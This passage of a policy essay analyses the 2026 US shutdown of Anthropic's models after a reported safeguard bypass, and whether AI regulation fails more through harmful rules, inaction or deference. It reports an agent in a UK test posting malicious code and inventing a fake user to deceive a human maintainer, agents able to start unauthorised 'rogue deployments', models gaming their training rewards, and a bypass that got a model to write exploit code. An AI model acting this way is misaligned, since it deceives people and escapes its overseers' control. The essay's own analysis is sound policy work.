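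Officials also distrusted Anthropic's control over who could use Mythos. The company had shown them a list of 111 organisations that would receive an earlier version, then disclosed that about 50 more already had it, according to the Post. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked, according to a source close to Anthropic. Officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos, according to one anonymous person cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic said the White House never raised this suspicion in their talks about the bypass and the export controls.

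The way officials eased the controls fits these concerns. They let vetted American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June but kept Fable, which anyone could use, offline for several more days.

Anthropic did not deny that Amazon had found a bypass. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. But when Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several less capable ones found the same weaknesses. Every model it tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic chose and ran these tests, so they are not neutral evidence, but officials could have repeated them using Amazon's report and a few public models.

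Outside specialists mostly agreed with Anthropic. The company showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents, because the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders ask every day. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) describes an open letter from 54 security professionals, including a former security chief of Facebook. They argued that other models had equivalent abilities and that the ban took good tools away from defenders. Some signatories work for security vendors and might have lost a useful product, but they also know the field well.

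The weak point in their argument is that a method that produces harmless results on easy tasks might also work on harder ones that only a Mythos-level model could do. Anthropic said the method exposed no such ability, and that no tester had found a way to defeat Fable's safeguards across a broad range of attacks. A government team could have tested this by trying the method on harder problems. The claim looks too weak on the public evidence to justify a worldwide shutdown, though classified evidence might change that.

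### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington within two days. The US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged the company's first changes inadequate, and that the company then made more. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and says it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with the view that the original safeguards were weak enough to create an emergency, but CAISI has not published its own account.

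The company also made broader promises to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, report serious bypasses quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. DW reports that Reuters saw Lutnick's letter lifting the restrictions, and that its terms included a commitment by Anthropic to look for and address security risks.

Earlier access could make official testers more effective. But Anthropic will also supply people to work alongside the officials who test its models, and it is drafting a scale for the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a bypass on four things:

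- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack;
- how easily someone could find it.

These criteria are sensible, and an agreed scale might have prevented the June confrontation. But if the government adopts the companies' scale without being able to test their scores, it will be deferring to several developers after overruling one on weak evidence.

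### Too little skill, unused skill or politics

The speed of the decision suggests officials could not assess Amazon's claim. Little more than a day passed between Jassy's call and the shutdown, and Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticizes the decision for lacking a formal testing process or agreed threshold. Officials also reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible at present. CAISI may also have been less capable than its reputation suggests. Transformer notes that Anthropic and OpenAI, in the documents published with their new models, credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none.

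But the government as a whole had relevant skill. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of safety, once led alignment work at OpenAI. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the NSA had about six Anthropic engineers on site to help it use Mythos. Comparing Fable with other models also did not take long. Anthropic had an answer by the evening of 12 June, although it had heard from Amazon earlier.

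If a lack of skill was the cause, more experts would help a great deal, mainly because they could end a shutdown sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reported bypass in ten is serious, that a serious one does 500 units of harm each day the model stays online, and that a shutdown does 20 units a day. Leaving the model online does an expected 50 units of harm a day, so officials who can't check the report should shut it down. If they then wait 19 days for a fix, the shutdown does 380 units of harm. A team that could check the report in one day would keep the model offline for the other 18 days only if the bypass proved serious, which would cut the expected harm to 20 + 0.1 × 360 = 56. On these numbers, the administration's caution was reasonable for the first day, and expertise would have avoided most of the harm after that.

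The public record better fits the explanation that the government had expertise but didn't use it. Politico listed seven officials who took part in the early discussions, according to Transformer, and none was from CAISI. Fall began technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, after the models had gone offline. Officials trusted CAISI and the NSA to judge the repairs, so they evidently thought both agencies were competent. The FAA's managers also had capable specialists and overruled them. However, the NSA may have supported the controls from the start, in which case the decision-makers listened to the NSA and paid little attention to CAISI.

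In that case, more engineers at CAISI would have produced a better assessment, but the same people would still have set it aside. A law would probably help more. Congress could require any order against a model to include a signed assessment from the government's testers, and require officials to publish it within a few weeks without the dangerous details. Anthropic has asked for something similar, a statutory process for blocking unsafe models that is "grounded in technical facts".

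There is also plenty of evidence that politics mattered. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company tried to stop the Pentagon from using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), anonymous officials complained about the company's attitude as much as its safeguards, and a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude might be enough to settle the dispute. Officials also regarded one security expert who had helped Anthropic as a "radical Democrat". If they discounted technical advice because of the adviser's politics, more advice would not have helped.

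Political hostility to Anthropic seems to explain how harshly the government acted better than why it acted at all. According to RANE (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted organisations. OpenAI's chief executive had sat beside Trump at the G7 summit nine days earlier. But the government made a request of OpenAI, while it gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline and threatened criminal penalties. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, denied that the Pentagon dispute played any part in the order. He said that Amodei had refused to fix the bypass, which a source close to Anthropic disputes. Bessent and the White House chief of staff later pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access.

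Hiring experts would do little to curb political motives and might help disguise them. An official who wants to punish a company can announce that government tests support the decision, and testers who aren't allowed to publish can't correct the official. The testers would need independence, and the company would need a court that could act before a shutdown had done most of its damage.

The likeliest explanation seems to be that the government had the technical expertise it needed but didn't use it, and that hostility made this worse. The people who made the decision may well have lacked technical knowledge, but experts within the government could have supplied it. The dates of CAISI's and the NSA's tests could overturn this explanation. If both agencies had reproduced Amazon's finding before 12 June and judged it serious, the order would look much more like expert regulation carried out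 clumsily. The administration could publish those dates without revealing anything about the bypass.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finalised the voluntary review framework in August. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published it.

Several critics argue that the framework works as a licensing system. In June, an anonymous source described the order against Anthropic to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". Two think tanks with very different politics reached similar conclusions. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the executive order was creating an involuntary system of approvals.

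A developer may legally decline the review, but officials have shown that they can use export law to take a model offline within hours. Going to court takes much longer than a developer can manage without its best product. A sensible company therefore submits its model and waits if officials ask it to. OpenAI did so with GPT-5.6, but said this should not become the long-term default.

The order gives no official the power to refuse a release, and a court might find the use of export law against Anthropic illegal. But a company deciding whether to launch next week still has to consider what officials might do. The arrangement also lacks features that make ordinary licensing tolerable, such as published criteria and a right of appeal.

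If developers do wait for approval, a shortage of government testers will delay safe models too, and decisions could bunch just before the 30-day limit, as the FDA's did before its deadlines. More testers would ease both problems but would not make the system fair. Because the threshold is not published, a developer that knows officials well may have a better idea of what they want to see than a smaller company does.

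Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether extra testers are improving anything. The government could keep the tests classified and still publish how many models it had reviewed, how long each review took, and how often it asked a developer to delay or change a release. Outsiders could then at least see whether Anthropic's models took longer to review than its rivals' did.

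## Which failure matters most for advanced AI risk

In June 2026 the US government forced two models offline on a claim it may not have checked, and in September the president asked developers to police themselves. The same government can evidently overreact and then do too little within a few months. Officials have limited time, so they need to know which failure does the most harm and whether hiring more engineers would prevent it. The ratings in this table are judgements based on the record up to December 2026.

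| | Harmful rules | Inaction | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is it now? | Fairly likely in the US, less so in the EU | Very likely | Very likely, especially in the EU |
| How bad could it be? | Usually limited, but severe if the rule raises the risk | Catastrophic | Catastrophic, with false assurance as well |
| Can governments reverse it in time? | Usually | Only before the disaster | Only if somebody notices |
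| Would more capacity change it? | Partly | A little, without authority | A good deal, with access |

### The case against a central regulator

Ball, who proposed competing private certifiers, fears a central AI regulator largely because so many people would want to influence it. Schools, hospitals, banks, law firms and media companies all have something to lose from AI. A central regulator would give them one place to lobby for rules that slow AI down or make it less useful, such as one requiring licensed professionals to review any AI output that competes with their work. Ball thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly instead of handing them to an agency as technical questions.

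He also expects rules to become outdated. As the frontier advances, a law that covers every model above a fixed threshold will eventually cover small firms that may be unable to comply. Many thresholds would also have missed the first reasoning models, which were clearly at the frontier but owed much of their ability to a later stage of training.

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, argues instead that licensing would entrench the largest developers. MRC Free Speech America (2026), an advocacy site, quotes him as saying in March that it "creates moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome". According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he would rather rely on product liability to discipline developers. Lawsuits can work well when the victims can sue and the company can pay, but they would do little about a loss of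 human control over AI.

The June order against Anthropic was probably a harmful rule, and officials could issue another like it. Harmful rules seem less likely in Europe, where the code of practice is flexible.

Most harmful rules waste money, delay useful products or protect large companies. The losses can be great, for instance if a rule delays a medicine developed with AI, but society can usually recover from them. A government can also repeal a bad rule; the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic after 18 days. Repeal doesn't always end the harm, as the old limits on encryption exports showed, and a rule that protects a powerful profession may be very hard to repeal.

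More capacity would prevent some harmful rules that come from ignorance, such as a threshold that misses the most dangerous models. It would do less to counter lobbying or political hostility. Ball accepts that the American and British institutes recruited able people. He worries more that agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and that Congress might underfund a regulator even if both parties supported its work. He says this happened to the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips.

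### The case that governments are doing too little

Paul Christiano led safety work at the American testing centre before joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In Toronto that November, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*), meaning that AI systems would be in charge and nobody, including the American president, could stop them. According to *Driverless* (Wells 2026), he considers this "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and would still consider the risk exceptionally high if governments slowed development.

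Christiano later said in an interview that the risk of AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). This is compatible with his earlier coin-flip estimate because he expects much of the danger to come after the first year.

He worries that training rewards a model for scoring well rather than for doing what people wanted, so more capable models learn to game the scoring. In Toronto he described a UK AISI test in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the code's human maintainer got in the way, the agent invented another user to vouch for it. UK AISI's investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice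 as Fast* (2026). Still, the agent was dealing with a real person on a real website, so a government's own tests can be dangerous if staff don't contain them properly.

Nobody can check Christiano's probabilities against past takeovers, and other experts would give much lower ones. He has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate, though. When he joined the board, he said that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to make the risk acceptable (quoted in Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

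METR, an evaluator with access to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reached a similar but more cautious conclusion in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It found that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small-scale "rogue deployment", in which they keep running without the company's permission, but that they lacked the means to make it withstand serious attempts to stop it. METR expected this limit to weaken substantially within months.

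Inaction is very likely because the US government has mostly chosen it. Sacks told CBS News in September that developers were responsible for making their technology safe, and said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). A government can change its mind at any time before a disaster happens, but it could not do so after a takeover in Christiano's sense.

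More engineers could give earlier and more credible warnings, but somebody with authority has to act on them. Sixteen years before the Grenfell Tower fire, Britain's housing department had a test showing that the cladding was dangerous.

### The case that a company's own standard can be worse than none

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that developers can steer regulators towards voluntary standards built around the developers' own evaluations. They do not rank this failure above the others, but their argument suggests a reason to do so. If officials approve a dangerous model because it passed a test they can't check, the approval gives false assurance. Legislators may then decide the problem no longer needs a law, and an employee who thinks the model is dangerous has to contradict the government as well as the company.

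A company's standard may be good, which weakens this argument. An official who relied on Anthropic's February risk report would have trusted evidence that METR considered weak. But an official who accepted the company's later view that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk would have agreed with METR.

Deference is especially likely in Europe, where a few dozen people have to judge the safeguards that 24 developers chose for themselves. It is also harder to reverse than a bad rule or a failure to act. Companies complain about bad rules and campaigners complain about inaction, but an approval that nobody has checked gives people little to complain about until something goes wrong.

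Capacity should help most here, because officials defer when they can't check. But it isn't enough by itself. The New York Fed's examiners were experts and still relied on banks for information. METR met a similar limit at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached any conclusion, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

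### When companies want different rules

Deferring to "industry" is harder when developers disagree about regulation. Sacks accuses Anthropic of capture. In Fortune's (2026) summary, he claims the company uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it could easily meet, which would remove startups and open-source models as competitors. He has also held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing".

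The accusation fits Stigler's theory. Ball also opposes a central regulator but is less worried about capture, because he thinks technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against rivals in recent decades. Sacks has acknowledged that Anthropic's motives might be ideological. He is also a venture capitalist, and startup investors have their own reasons to want light rules.

A sincere motive would not settle whether this is capture, because Carpenter and Moss's test requires an accuser to show that Anthropic moved policy away from the public interest. A strict rule does that if AI is fairly safe, but it may serve the public very well if Christiano is right.

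A regulator that adopted one developer's standard without checking it would harm that developer's rivals and defer to the developer at the same time. Rivals would have to pay for tests designed around the developer's models, and the tests might still miss the dangers in them. Rivals would probably object, which would make the problem easier to notice, but officials would still need a way to tell fair objections from selfish ones.

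Engineers could check a proposed test by training known faults into several openly available models and seeing whether the test finds them. They would not need a developer's permission, and a test that missed obvious faults would be a poor standard whoever wrote it. A standard that worked might still cost small companies too much. Weighing its benefits against the loss of competition is a political decision as well as a technical one.

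### How the ranking depends on the risk

A simple expected-loss comparison with illustrative numbers shows why people rank the failures differently. Suppose that, without intervention, a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000 has probability *p*.

- A strict rule costs 20 and halves the risk, so the expected loss is 20 + 500*p*.
- Inaction costs nothing and leaves the risk as it is, so the expected loss is 1,000*p*.
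- Deference leaves the risk as it is, but false assurance increases the harm by a fifth, so the expected loss is 1,200*p*.

| Probability of catastrophe | Strict rule | Inaction | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 10 | 12 |
| 3% | 35 | 30 | 36 |
| 10% | 70 | 100 | 120 |

If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent, the strict rule is clearly the worst choice. Deference becomes worse than the rule at just under 3 per cent, and inaction does at 4 per cent. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely should therefore worry most about harmful rules, as Sacks does, while someone who accepts Christiano's 10 per cent should worry more about deference and inaction.

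The strict rule does more harm than good below 4 per cent and is worth having above it. Much of the argument over which failure is worst is therefore about how dangerous AI is, and the two sides may not disagree about regulators at all.

The switching point also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. If the harm were 10,000 instead of 1,000, the strict rule would be better than inaction once the probability passed 0.4 per cent. Many people would consider the loss of human control far worse than that relative to the cost of any rule, so even a small probability could justify strict rules.

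Deference is worse than inaction in this example only because the company's standard removes none of the risk. If it removed more than a sixth, deference would be better, even with false assurance. A regulator's engineers could try to find out whether the standard removes that much.

The comparison also assumes that the strict rule works. A rule that cost 20 and raised the risk by 30 per cent would be worse than either inaction or deference at every probability. Christiano's argument suggests how a rule could raise the risk. He thinks developers' security is so poor that an adversary could steal their models or methods and race ahead if they slowed down for safety. A government that ordered a slowdown without first improving security might therefore make a catastrophe more likely. People who think the risk is high have as much reason to want competent regulators as those who think it is low.

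*Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, proposes a policy for governments that don't know which side is right. They would avoid heavy regulation for now, while giving officials the power to gather information, protecting whistleblowers, and building the ability to test models before release. These steps would cost taxpayers money but put little burden on developers. The plan is attractive if the probability of catastrophe is near the switching point, because better information could show which side of it we are on. But Winter and Bullock also assume that institutions take a long time to build, so a government following the plan has to start building them well before it needs them.

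### How much could be ready in time

The main evidence that governments may have less time than they expected is METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also found no shortage of computing power or data holding progress back.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 times the old rate when the analysis includes other developers' models. Progress on messier work may also be slower.

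Five days after METR's report, the forecasting group AI Futures Project moved its predicted dates earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

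In August, the most bullish forecaster gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that month that their forecasts had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Forecasts that have moved so far in the three months since could move back.

METR's estimate was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI is speeding up progress by 1.7 times. Even their most aggressive August model had given that less than a 4 per cent chance. They say they could not reach strong conclusions about why the model was wrong, and that their new modelling may contain errors. Christiano also cites METR's finding, so the two warnings are less independent than they look, and both rest partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

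Building a large technical unit has recently taken about two years. Britain founded its institute in November 2023, and it had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The European AI Act became law in August 2024, but the evaluation unit had only 36 people two years later. A government that started in December 2026 might have a similar unit at the end of 2028, a year or more after the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher. If AI progress were twice as fast as before, those two years would bring as much progress as four used to, so some of the unit's early training would be out of date before it was fully staffed.

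Hiring is still worthwhile. The forecast could easily be wrong by several years, in which case the unit would be ready in time. Even if the forecast is right, the unit will have powerful models to oversee in 2029, provided humans still control them. But a government that takes the forecast seriously can't rely on hiring alone.

A small team can do useful work much sooner if it has access. METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and used internal data that no government body is known to have seen. Few agencies could match METR's skill, but several could afford a team of that size.

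Access can also come quickly. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company promised stronger outside assessment in September and had started giving a METR team employee-like access by mid-October. A legal right to the same access would be more reliable than a company's permission. Extending the EU's powers to models that developers are still testing internally would probably help the existing 36 staff more than doubling their number would.

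Even a small team needs protection from capture. One member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic and received an offer, but declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. If a non-profit has this problem during an eleven-week project, a government that borrows experts in a hurry should expect it too, and METR's remedy would be easy to copy.

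A government can act fastest by using its authority. The US government took Anthropic's models offline within about nine hours of its first demand. It could do the same if a model were truly dangerous, but acting fast without a technical check is also the most likely way to produce a harmful rule. A few testers on call would reduce that risk, and a government could borrow them from universities or federal research centres, as the Dallas savings and loan office borrowed examiners from other districts.

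AI might let small teams do more. Ball argues that nobody can govern frontier AI well without using it. METR used free computing credits from Anthropic mostly to analyse data. A regulator that did the same would depend on a product of the company it was investigating. It could reduce that problem by using a rival's model and having people check a sample of the results.

Some urgent work, such as testing developers' security, doesn't require the scarcest experts. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training methods until they have fixed their security, which he thinks would take at least a few months and possibly six to twelve. He admits that few people share this view, but a government could test security without ordering a pause. He says "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal systems, so ordinary security specialists could probably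 find many of the weaknesses. Banks, armies and software companies already train such specialists, so a government could hire them without recruiting from the developers they would inspect. They would still need permission to enter and the power to require repairs.
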